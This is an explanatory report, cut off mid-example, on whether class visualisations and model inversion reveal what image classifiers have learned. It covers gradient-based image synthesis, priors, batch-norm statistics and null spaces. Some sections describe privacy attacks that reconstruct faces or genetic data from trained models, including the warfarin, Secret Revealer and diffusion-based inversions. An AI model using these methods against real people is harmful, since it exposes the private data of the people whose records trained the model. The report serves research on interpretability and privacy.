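# Do class visualisations and model inversion show what a neural network has learned?

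## What would it mean to recover what a classifier has learned?

Class visualisation and model inversion are methods for working backwards through a neural network. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cow" or "dumbbell". Class visualisation starts from a label and builds an input that makes the trained classifier's score for that class as high as possible. Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct inputs typical of its training data, or the training examples themselves. In this report, a *reconstruction* is any input synthesised from a trained network and offered as evidence of what the network has learned.

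People often read reconstructions as pictures of what the network has learned. Whether they are right depends partly on how the images were made and partly on what "learned" means.

### Scores, gradients and labels

A classifier is a function that takes a grid of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel, and outputs one number per class, called the class score (or logit). A last step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class *c* is exp(*S_c*) divided by the sum of exp(*S_j*) over all classes *j*, where *S_c* is the score for *c*. An image's cow probability can therefore rise either because its cow score rises or because all its other scores fall.

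The network computes scores from pixels using its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds labelled images to the network, measures how far the output is from the correct labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It works out which way to adjust the weights from the gradient, a list of how much the error would change for a small change in each weight.

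The same calculus can be applied to the input instead of the weights. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the input lists how the cow score would change for a small change in each pixel. If the score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, this gradient would be the list of those weights, the same for every image. In a deep network, it differs from image to image and describes the score only for images very close to the current one. Class visualisation typically starts from random noise or a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along this gradient to raise the score.

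The gradient also leads to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Networks with superhuman scores at recognising objects can fail completely after such changes (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). According to *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017), climbing the gradient without constraints produces an image full of noise and high-frequency patterns. The network responds strongly to these patterns, which seem closely related to adversarial examples. To get a recognisable picture, researchers add a *prior*, which is information about what images look like that comes from outside the classifier's class score.

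A *hard label* names one class, while a *soft label* is a network's full list of class probabilities for an input. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". A hard label omits that information. They used soft labels to train a small network, the *student*, to imitate a large trained network, the *teacher*. Buciluă and colleagues had already fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble in 2006, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) recounts.

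Hinton and colleagues also preferred to think of a network's knowledge as the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. If the knowledge were the weights, a network of a different size could never have the same knowledge. The mapping covers every possible grid of pixels, nearly all of which look like static, and even a few thousand images could not display it. A reconstruction can therefore only summarise the mapping, and it may summarise one aspect well and another badly.

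### Where the two methods come from

By 2009 researchers could easily display what the first layer of an image network responds to, because that layer's weights form small pictures, often of edges or strokes. Deeper layers could not be displayed this way. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed searching for the input that most activates a chosen unit, a method they called activation maximisation. They tried it on networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square. For a given unit, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. This result surprised them and supported the idea that the pattern characterises the unit. With patches 20 pixels square, the search no longer settled on a single pattern.

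They wanted a qualitative understanding, like the kind neuroscientists seek when they study single neurons. They acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing their visualisation methods and judged the results by eye.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved the search to the output of a classifier with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training photographs. Each output unit stands for a known class, so they could present the resulting image as the network's "notion of the class". They maximised the class score rather than the probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. Elsewhere in the paper they claim more modestly that the image is representative of the class "in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model". That is nearly true by construction, since the search was for an image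 with a high score, and it leaves open whether the image also shows how the network handles photographs. They displayed the class images without evaluating them quantitatively, though they did evaluate a companion technique, which marks the influential pixels in a given photograph, by using it to locate objects.

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google wanted to use such images to catch errors in training. Their images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the training photographs might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

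Model inversion began in security research, and its first case did not involve images. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from age, height, other background facts and two genes. They imagined an attacker who has the model, knows a patient's dose and some of the background, and wants to infer the patient's variants of the two genes. The attack runs the model on each candidate record that fits what the attacker knows. It gives more weight to records that are common in the population and to those whose predicted dose is close to the real one. Then it returns the genetic variant with the greatest total weight.

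The attack beat guessing from population frequencies by up to 22 percentage points. It did about 4 points better on patients whose records were used to train the model than on other patients. Much of its success must have come from a pattern that holds for patients in general, since genes affect warfarin doses in everybody. Only the 4-point gap is evidence that the model leaked something about the particular patients it was trained on.

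In 2015 Fredrikson and two of the same co-authors, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart, applied the attack to face recognition, where the label is a person's name and the attacker tries to reconstruct the face. Here inversion and class visualisation are hard to tell apart as techniques, since both adjust an input to raise the score of a class, but their aims differ. A bizarre picture with a high score may be an excellent result for a researcher who wants to find out what the classifier responds to, but it is a failure for an attacker who wants to find out something about a real person.

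### Three meanings of faithfulness

So there is no single standard for a good reconstruction. Its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches the network, can be judged against the network's behaviour on real inputs, the cues the network uses, or its training data.

A reconstruction is faithful to behaviour if someone who studies it can predict how the network will classify actual photographs. A *cue* is a property of the input that changes the classifier's output, and a reconstruction is faithful to the cues if it displays them without making other properties look equally important. A reconstruction is faithful to the training data if it resembles the examples from which the network learned. That could mean resembling typical examples or, more demandingly, particular ones, and the warfarin study shows why this distinction matters.

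Photographs of cows are the standard example of how what a classifier detects can differ from the category it names. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three such photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two photographs taken by the sea. Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper's main experiment had a similar result. Classifiers of wild animals mislabelled 19% of images from camera locations that had supplied training data and 41% of images from new locations in the same region. Geirhos and colleagues interpret the cow case as a shortcut, because a classifier can do well by detecting grass if most cows in the training photographs stand on it.

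In the extreme case, a cow detector's score would depend only on grass, and its reconstruction for "cow" might be an empty meadow. That image would show the cue perfectly, though it would be worthless as a picture of a cow and would differ from the training photographs, which had cows in them. It would also be a decent guide to the detector's behaviour, since anyone who took it at face value would correctly predict that the detector responds to empty meadows and misses cows on beaches.

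Suppose a different method, with a strong prior about what photographs look like, produces a realistic cow standing in the same meadow. This image is misleading about the cue the classifier uses, even though it resembles the training data much more closely. A person looking at it can't tell that the classifier relies entirely on the grass and would give the same answer if the cow were removed.

A reconstruction can also match a classifier's behaviour without showing which cue the classifier uses. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could solve this task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All of these rules do well on test images of the same kind, so such tests can't show which one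 the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. A reconstruction in the form of a neat star would have been good enough to predict the network's answers on the ordinary test images, but it would have wrongly suggested that the network relied on shape.

As Geirhos and colleagues note, training a classifier rewards any feature that reliably separates the classes in a given dataset, and doesn't require the classifier to learn what realistic examples look like. This is a general reason to doubt that it learns what a whole cow looks like. Yet Mordvintsev and colleagues were surprised by how much of the information needed to *generate* images they found in networks trained only to discriminate. They got recognisable pictures only after they imposed a prior that made neighbouring pixels correlate as they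 do in natural images, so we can't tell from the pictures alone how much of the result to credit to the network.

### The argument from downstream accuracy

One way to evaluate reconstructions without judging them by eye is to train a new network, the student, on them and measure its accuracy on real test data, called its *downstream accuracy*. In *Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations*, Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2019) wanted to build small classifiers that could detect sleep apnoea on a phone, without sharing patients' recordings. They trained a teacher on real data, synthesised inputs from it by activation maximisation, and trained students on those inputs. They reasoned that a student without access to the original data could learn to classify real data only by extracting the knowledge the teacher had accumulated. On handwritten digits, their best students came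 within two points of the teacher's accuracy.

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The reconstructions came from the teacher alone.
2. A student that trained only on the reconstructions classifies real data well.
3. The student could have got this ability only from the reconstructions.
4. Therefore, the reconstructions contain what the teacher learned.

The argument is attractive because it replaces an impression with a number, and because a student that starts from random weights has no other obvious source of knowledge about cows or digits. But it depends heavily on how several of its words are understood.

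The condition "alone" is hard to satisfy strictly. Any prior brings in information about images from elsewhere, and a strong enough prior could supply a good part of what the task requires. Outside information can also enter less obviously. Nikolaidis and colleagues deliberately gave their image generator no extra prior, but they kept producing images from fresh starting points until the student's accuracy on the test data stopped improving, so the decision when to stop depended on real data. This probably let in only a little information.

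Whether a student performs well depends on the baseline. Random guessing is a very low baseline, so it is more informative to compare the student with one trained on images that are not derived from the teacher.

The weakest premise is that the student's ability could have come only from the reconstructions. A student trains on pairs of images and labels, and the teacher usually supplies the labels too. Soft labels carry information about how the teacher relates the classes to one another, and they might do so even when the images are rather uninformative. The student's own design may also contribute to the ability.

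The word "contain" is also ambiguous, because synthesised images seem to contain information that a network can use and people mostly cannot. Nikolaidis and colleagues synthesised 100 images from a teacher that sorts photographs into ten classes, and asked five people to name the class of each. The people matched the teacher on between 16 and 40 images, while a network with the teacher's architecture, trained on the real photographs, matched it on 89. The useful information might be patterns that people cannot see, or *dataset artefacts*, such as watermarks and typical backgrounds that happen to predict the label. It might also be *generic features*, edges and textures that would help with almost any image task. In each case, the student could succeed while a person who studied the images formed a wrong idea of how the teacher tells a cat from a dog.

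Finally, downstream accuracy is a poor guide to what *the teacher* in particular learned, because it counts right answers, and all good classifiers for a task share most of those. A closer measure is *agreement*, the share of real inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose both are 90% accurate. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every input. If they err on entirely different inputs, they agree on only 80%. Downstream accuracy is the same in both cases, but the student has reproduced the teacher's behaviour only in the first. Even perfect agreement on ordinary test images would not show that the two use the same cues, since a student that used shape could agree with a teacher that used position on every star and moon in the test set.

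## How are the images made, and how much comes from outside the network?

Researchers hardly ever reconstruct images from the network alone, because a classifier's output does not contain enough information to determine a picture of a class. They have to add information from elsewhere, and their methods differ mainly in what they add.

### What a classifier leaves out

To draw a typical cow, one has to know which images are probable given the label "cow". The usual notation for this is p(x|y), where x is an image and y a class. A classifier computes the reverse, p(y|x), the probability of the label given the image. Bayes' rule connects the two:

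p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y)

For a fixed class y, p(y) is constant, so p(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x) · p(x). The factor p(x) is how common an image x is among all images, whatever its label, and the classifier's output contains no estimate of it. Suppose a classifier gives a cow probability of 0.99 to both a photograph of a cow and a patch of static. The photograph still has a much higher p(x|y), because images like it are far more common than static like that.

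Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used this rule to bring many earlier methods under one formula. At each step, the search changes the image by

ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + random noise of size ε₃

The first term moves the image towards images in general, and the second towards a higher probability for the chosen class. The noise keeps the search from returning the same picture every time. The settings (0, 1, 0) leave only the classifier, and the search then tends to produce "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but the classifier labels with high confidence. A penalty on large pixel values corresponds to (λ, 1, 0), with a bell-shaped distribution used for p(x). Adding even this mild penalty means making a very crude assumption about images, that each pixel varies independently of its neighbours.

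Fooling images can be made without following gradients. *SPOOF* (2025) describes how researchers in 2015 used an evolutionary algorithm to generate abstract patterns that AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, classified with near certainty. The algorithm used only the network's outputs.

### A classifier with three pixels

The division of labour is easiest to see when the class score is a weighted sum of pixels, w·x. Suppose a researcher maximises

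w·x − μ‖x − m‖²

where m is a reference image, such as the average photograph, and μ sets how heavily the search penalises distance from it. The gradient is w − 2μ(x − m), which is zero at

x* = m + w/(2μ)

If an image has three pixels, with w = (3, −1, 0), m = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and μ = 5, then w/(2μ) is (0.3, −0.1, 0) and the resulting image, m + w/(2μ), is (0.5, 0.4, 0.9). The classifier brightened the first pixel and darkened the second. The third has zero weight, so its value comes entirely from the prior. It is also the brightest pixel, so a viewer might well take it for the most prominent feature of the class.

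The classifier doesn't determine the value of μ either. With μ = 50 the result is (0.23, 0.49, 0.9), which is almost the reference image. With μ = 0.5 it is (3.2, −0.5, 0.9), and the first two values are impossible if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

Features that all classes share tend to get little or no weight in w. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so weighting such features doesn't help the classifier. In ordinary training, each example raises the correct class's score by exactly as much as it lowers the other scores in total, so the changes to the classes' weights sum to zero. If the classes are cow, horse and sheep, "four legs" may have almost no weight for any of them. A picture made from the cow weights shows what separates cows from horses and sheep, which may be quite different from what a cow looks like. A deep network is not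 linear, but its last layer usually is, so the same reasoning applies to the features that reach that layer.

The weights can also reflect features that have nothing to do with the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. The first pixel is a signal s plus a disturbance d, and the second pixel is d alone. The best way to recover s is to subtract the second pixel from the first, so the weights are (1, −1), even though the second pixel by itself carries no information about s. Statisticians call such a pixel a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests that lighting or weather could play this role in photographs. Using gradients doesn't avoid the problem, because the gradients of a linear model are its weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*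 (2021) makes this point about methods for explaining single predictions. A class visualisation built from these weights would darken the second pixel, as if darkness there were typical of the class.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) restates an older distinction between filters and patterns that applies here. The *filter* is the set of weights that best detects a concept, while the *pattern* is how the input changes when the concept changes. The filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where v is the pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together. The filter and pattern match only if all inputs vary equally and independently, which pixels in photographs do not.

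Multiplying the filter w by the covariance Σ recovers the pattern. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which removes the misleading second pixel. A search does the same if its penalty uses the covariance, μ(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m), because the solution is then m + Σw/(2μ). This is the best argument for a good prior, because it shows that a prior can correct a picture as well as make it prettier. But Σ is a property of the images and can't be worked out from w.

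The correction also makes the picture less faithful to the cues the classifier uses. In the three-pixel example, suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and the third tends to be dark in real images when the first is bright, with a covariance of −0.5. The same search now returns (0.5, 0.4, 0.75). The third pixel has changed, although the classifier still ignores it. The picture is more faithful to the data, but it now shows a property that merely accompanies the cue.

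### Penalties, shifts and rotations

The method of Simonyan and colleagues is the three-pixel search applied to a deep network. They started from an image of zeros, maximised *S_c*(I) − λ‖I‖² over images I, and added the average training image to the result. The network had been trained on photographs with that average subtracted, so the penalty pulls the picture towards the average photograph, which corresponds to m. They also tried maximising the class probability, but the results were "not visually prominent". The search can increase that probability by lowering the other classes' scores instead of raising the chosen one. The softmax may also make the search harder, according to *Feature Visualization*, which reports that the problem goes away with a strong prior.

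A norm penalty does little to reduce the high-frequency noise in images from an unconstrained search. Part of it seems to come from the network's architecture. Many image networks shrink the image as they process it, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring values, and these operations produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

One remedy is to suppress high frequencies directly, by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (the "total variation") or by blurring the image slightly at each step. This also suppresses genuine edges. Another is to move the image around, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. These movements add no photographs,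 but they do add the assumption that an object in a photograph remains the same object when the camera moves a little.

The team also changed how the search measures distance. They described the image by its spatial frequencies, scaled to have equal energy, and removed the correlations between colours, which they had measured in the training set. In the linear case, this amounts to multiplying the gradient by an estimate of Σ. They could not tell whether the new measure only speeds up the search or changes where it ends. The difference hardly matters to a viewer, because they stopped the search before it converged, so the finished image depends on the path the search took.

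These simple priors are still used. *SALVE* (2025) combines the norm penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise features that a second network extracted from a classifier's internal activity.

### Searching inside an image generator

A more powerful approach is to learn p(x) from photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. They searched for the code z that maximises

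Φ_c(G(z)) − λ‖z‖

where Φ_c is the class score of the network under study. Both networks stay fixed, and only the code changes. The search can therefore return only images that G is able to draw.

Much of what the generator contributes comes from real photographs. It had learned to rebuild images from ImageNet given only the activity of a late layer of a classifier called CaffeNet. ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs on which the classifier was trained. The researchers also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs produce. They tried random settings for the search and kept those that gave the best-looking images, so the results also depend on human taste. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

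The results were far more lifelike than earlier ones. To test whether they reflected the classifier or the generator, the researchers trained three new classifiers with 2,000 classes each. Half the classes contained normal photographs and half contained altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The researchers used the same generator as before, and the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail.

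This is good evidence that the generator doesn't determine everything in the images, since it had learned only from normal photographs. But it is an easy test for the method. Each classifier had to tell altered photographs of a bird from normal ones, so the alteration was what separated the two classes, and such properties are the most likely to affect a class score. The experiment is much weaker evidence about properties that every class shares or that merely accompany the object.

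The researchers argued that a photograph of a lawn mower on grass doesn't reveal whether the classifier responds to the grass, whereas grass in a synthesised image gives more confidence that it does. That inference is sound for a search with a weak prior. It is weaker for a generator trained on photographs of mowers on grass, because the generator could add the grass even if the classifier doesn't respond to it. *Feature Visualization* describes the same trade-off for priors in general, with stronger priors making the pictures more like the network's usual inputs but also more likely to contain misleading correlations.

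The generator produced the best images when the network under study was CaffeNet, whose features it had learned to decode, and worse ones as the architecture grew less similar. A viewer comparing two networks could easily mistake this for a difference in what they had learned. The images also varied little. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues noted that repeated searches for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, produced close-ups of one plant on a green background. These resembled the training photographs that activated the class most, while random photographs of cardoons were much more varied. A better model of which codes are probable made the images more diverse, but the added diversity came from that prior.

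Privacy researchers adopted the same idea for attacks on face recognition. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator G and a discriminator D that learns to tell generated images from real ones. They then looked for the code that minimises a *prior loss* plus an *identity loss*:

−D(G(z)) − 100 · log C(G(z))

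Here C is the probability that the target classifier gives to the chosen person. The first term penalises images that D scores as unrealistic, and the second penalises images for which C is low. They ran the search from five random codes and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

The GAN was trained on faces, but never on those of the people to be reconstructed. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that it could therefore supply only features common to all faces, and that anything specific to a person must come from the classifier. This is true of the person's identity, but the public and private sets came from splitting one collection of celebrity photographs, so the GAN could also learn the collection's typical poses, lighting and framing. A reconstruction may match a private photograph in all these respects even if none of them came from the classifier.

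Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured how much of the classifier's gradient can affect an image made by a generator. From any given image, a small change in the code can move the image only in certain directions, and any part of the gradient that points elsewhere has no effect. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto those directions, which is 1 if the whole gradient has an effect and 0 if none of it does. If the code has k numbers and the image has d, a random direction scores about √(k/d), which is 0.090 for their small faces (k = 100, d = 12,288) and 0.058 for their larger ones (k = 512, d = 150,528).

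The actual gradients scored only slightly higher. At a cosine of 0.09, the generator keeps less than 1% of the gradient's squared length. The classifier's confidence still climbed steadily during the search, so this small part is enough to guide it. The discarded part also raises the class score, and more steeply than the part that is kept. Peng and colleagues describe the generator as removing noise, which is fair if the aim is to obtain a face, but what it removes is part of the classifier's behaviour that the finished face does not show.

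The two-part objective is still standard in late 2026. *Confidently Wrong*, by Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), describes attacks that begin by drawing many random codes and keeping those the classifier is most confident about. It also shows that the search can fail even with a good generator. Some classifiers are confident about a broad range of strangers' faces, so the search reaches near-maximal confidence and stalls while the image is still far from the intended person.

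Newer priors also use the classifier, which makes it harder to separate what each contributes. In *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. For each person in the private data, they ran the classifier on all the public photographs and picked those that scored highest for that person. They trained the diffusion model on these photographs of strangers, labelled as that person, and then adjusted it using the classifier's feedback. The final search again adds a prior loss to a classification loss. The realism of the resulting faces comes from photographs of other people, which the classifier selected.

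### Statistics left over from training

Some information about p(x) is stored inside the network, though not in its class scores. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of internal activity to a standard mean and variance. During training, these layers keep running averages of each channel's mean and variance, and the finished network needs them to work.

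Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, built a method called DeepInversion on these leftovers. Starting from random noise, it minimises

L(x, y) + α₁ · TV(x) + α₂ · ‖x‖ + α₃ · Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖ )

L is the classification loss, which is low when the network assigns x to class y, and TV is the total variation. In the last term, μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the means and variances that the synthesised images produce in layer l, while m_l and v_l are the stored values. The images must therefore produce roughly the same average activity in every layer as the training photographs did. A variant also rewards images on which the teacher and a student disagree, to make the set more varied.

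The stored statistics make a large difference. Yin and colleagues synthesised images from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and showed them to four other networks trained on ImageNet. Those networks assigned 7% to 28% of the images to the intended class when the images were made without the term that uses the statistics, and 80% to 94% when they were made with it. In one test on small photographs, a student network trained on the synthesised images reached 30% accuracy without the term and 91% with it.

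Yin and colleagues stress that the method uses no information beyond the trained network, which is true in that it uses no outside photographs. But the added term is not specific to any class, because the stored values average over training images of all classes. They partially describe p(x), the missing factor in Bayes' rule. ResNet-50 stores 26,560 means and as many variances, but no covariances between channels. These values record statistics of the data that passed through the network during training, whereas the weights were tuned to reduce errors. Whether the network has "learned" them is partly a matter of definition, but they are not evidence of what its class scores depend on.

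The statistics also constrain a whole batch of images rather than each one (1,216 at a time for ImageNet), so one odd image can pass if others compensate for it. The pictures also have similar colours and backgrounds, with plain green for grass and plain blue for sea, and this similarity remains unexplained. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network may retain only the details that matter for classification, or that the similarity may come from starting every search with the same kind of noise. They also saw the style change with the settings, which they chose for the small photographs to maximise student accuracy.

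If a network has no suitable statistics, researchers can get them from another source. *MIMIC* (2025) inverts models that handle both pictures and text. It can take its target statistics from images made by Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, using the prompt "A photorealistic image of" followed by the name of the class. Unlike the values used in DeepInversion, these statistics are specific to the class and come from a different model. If the inversion produces a yellow school bus, the colour may therefore come partly from Stable Diffusion.

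The table sorts the ingredients of the main methods by origin.

| Method | Class score | Other statistics tied to the network | Other data and human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | How the picture departs from the average photograph | Average training image | Strength of the penalty |
| Shifts, rotations and frequency penalties | Which patterns build up | None | Colour correlations from the training set; assumptions about movement and smoothness |
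| Generator search (2016) | Which code to choose | CaffeNet features, which the generator learned to decode | ImageNet photographs; settings chosen by eye |
| GAN-based inversion | Which code to choose | Internal features, used to keep the generator's output varied | Photographs of other people's faces |
| DeepInversion | Which class the picture belongs to | Mean and variance of every channel | Smoothness and size penalties; settings chosen by student accuracy |

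### How many inputs fit one class?

We can also find out what the class score contributes by leaving out the prior and looking at all the inputs that produce the same score. In the three-pixel example, the images (0.5, 0.4, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.1, 0) both score 1.1, as does every other image that differs from them only in directions that don't affect the score. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, these directions form the *null space*, the set of all δ with Wδ = 0. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) explains that adding any such δ to an input x leaves the layer's output unchanged, because W(x + δ) = Wx. A one-layer classifier of handwritten digits turns 784 pixels into ten scores, so its null space has at least 774 dimensions.

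*Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) uses null spaces to run a network backwards. The algorithm starts from the desired output, such as a high probability for "7" and low ones for the other digits, and works out scores that would produce it. It then undoes one layer at a time. For each layer, it reverses the activation function, which has to be one-to-one, and computes an input that would give the required values, using the pseudoinverse (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none). It then adds a random vector from the layer's null space. When it reaches the pixels, it runs the network forwards to check the answer.

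They tried this on digit classifiers with one, two and six layers, which were 91.5% to 96.9% accurate. They also tested two vision transformers, a more modern design, which were 95.7% and 99.8% accurate on digits. For these they used a different procedure, which starts from a random image and solves numerically for one that produces the desired output. Every network assigned the resulting images a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images from the one-layer network bore some resemblance to digits. All the others looked like random noise, and the noisiest came from the most accurate network.

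The digits are faintly visible in the one-layer case because the pseudoinverse returns the smallest input that fits, which is a blend of the network's ten weight patterns, and because the random vectors here were small. Favouring small inputs is itself a kind of prior. Pattichis and colleagues conclude that the images become more random as networks become more complex. That fits their results, but they also used a different inversion method for the transformers than for the other networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

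They also describe the backward algorithm as generating all possible inputs for a given output. In practice it generates only some of them, because it discards directions that a layer transmits only weakly and draws its random vectors at one chosen scale. That claim isn't needed for the central result, which is that a classifier can classify nearly every real digit correctly and still give the same confident answer to a vast number of inputs that look nothing like a digit.

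A large contribution from the prior is almost inevitable. An ImageNet classifier typically takes in 150,528 numbers and returns 1,000 scores. Fixing all 1,000 scores generally still leaves about 149,500 dimensions in which the image can vary. A recognisable cow with a high cow score is therefore one of an enormous set of images with the same scores, and the prior largely determined which one was produced. The picture shows that the set includes cow-like images, but not that an image has to be cow-like to get those scores.

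These networks may still detect sensible features in real images. Static of this kind almost never appears among scanned digits or holiday photographs, so training does not teach a classifier to reject it. A digit classifier could rely on the shapes of strokes whenever an image contains them, even if almost all the possible inputs that it scores highly are noise.

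## Do class visualisations explain how a network treats real photographs?

A class image can explain how a network treats photographs only if it gets its high score in roughly the way photographs do. If a network recognises cats by their ears and whiskers, a good class image for "cat" should activate the same ear and whisker detectors as photographs of cats. The evidence so far suggests that class images made by maximising a score mostly fail this test. People can learn something from synthesised images about how a network responds to photographs, but usually no more than they learn from looking at other photographs.

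### Comparing activity inside the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how Inception-V1, an older classifier that many visualisation researchers have studied, processes class images and photographs. They visualised units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. They picked ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and made ten class images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. Then they ran these and real photographs through the network and recorded the activations in every layer.

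To compare two inputs, they ranked a layer's activations from lowest to highest for each input and correlated the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The raw numbers are hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common, so they rescaled them for each layer:

similarity = (r_image − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

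Here r_image is the average correlation between class images and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. If these values are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20 in some layer, the similarity is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20), or 0.2. A similarity of 1 means that a class image is as similar to a photograph of its class as another photograph of that class is, and 0 means that it is no more similar than a photograph of a different class.

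Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the class images scored near 0, meaning that a cat class image produced activity no closer to that of a cat photograph than to that of a pizza photograph. Similarity rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because the search increases the activity of a last-layer unit, which requires the layers just before it to produce activity that drives that unit. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

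Moderate unfamiliarity doesn't explain these low scores. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other collections of photographs. One has new pictures of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers lose 10 to 15 points of accuracy, and the other has only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection were still much more alike than a class image and a photograph. But both collections consist of photographs, so we can't tell how unusual a score near 0 is for other kinds of picture. A pencil drawing of a cat would presumably also produce unusual activity in layers that detect textures, even though a good drawing can show accurately what a cat looks like.

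Geirhos and colleagues accept that a class image may differ from photographs in its low-level features. They are worried because the low scores extend into layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts. If the part detectors that respond to real cats don't respond to the class image, the image can't show what they do, which is a serious problem for anyone using it to explain how the network recognises a cat in a photograph.

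I would put less weight on the exact scores, for reasons that have to do with how the comparison works.

The correlation depends on where a feature appears as well as whether it appears, because it compares each channel at each position. The largest layer contributes 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions. If an ear detector responds in the corner of one image and the centre of another, that counts as a mismatch. Class images often repeat a pattern across the whole frame, while photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much this matters. The scale also magnifies small differences in layers where the class of a photograph has little effect on the activity, although the researchers dropped layers in which r_same and r_different were less than 0.01 apart.

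They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy visualisation. Their example is a cow detector that responds only to grass. A realistic class image of a cow in a meadow would be misleading but would still pass, because it activates much the same units as the training photographs do. Actual photographs that strongly activate a unit also pass automatically, but they don't show which part of the scene the unit responds to.

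Whether a class visualisation must pass the test depends on the claim it is used to support. An image that fails in most layers doesn't show how the network processes photographs from pixels to label, but it could still show one cue correctly, as a drawing can. The test has covered only one network and one way of making the images, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer networks or methods.

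### What a maximum leaves open

People who study a class image usually want to know how the network will respond to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues asked how much even a perfect visualisation could help with this. If someone knows the inputs at which a unit's response f is lowest and highest, and the response at both, how well can they predict f(x) for another input x?

Guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest response can't be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any function and any method of prediction, there is another function of the same kind, with the same extremes, on which the method is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This remains true if the person predicting knows that the function is a neural network, or that it is monotone, meaning that it never changes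 direction. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, they proved that the error can reach at least a quarter of the range. In all these cases, the person can't reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two simple functions show the problem. On the interval from 0 to 1, let

f(x) = x and g(x) = x⁵⁰

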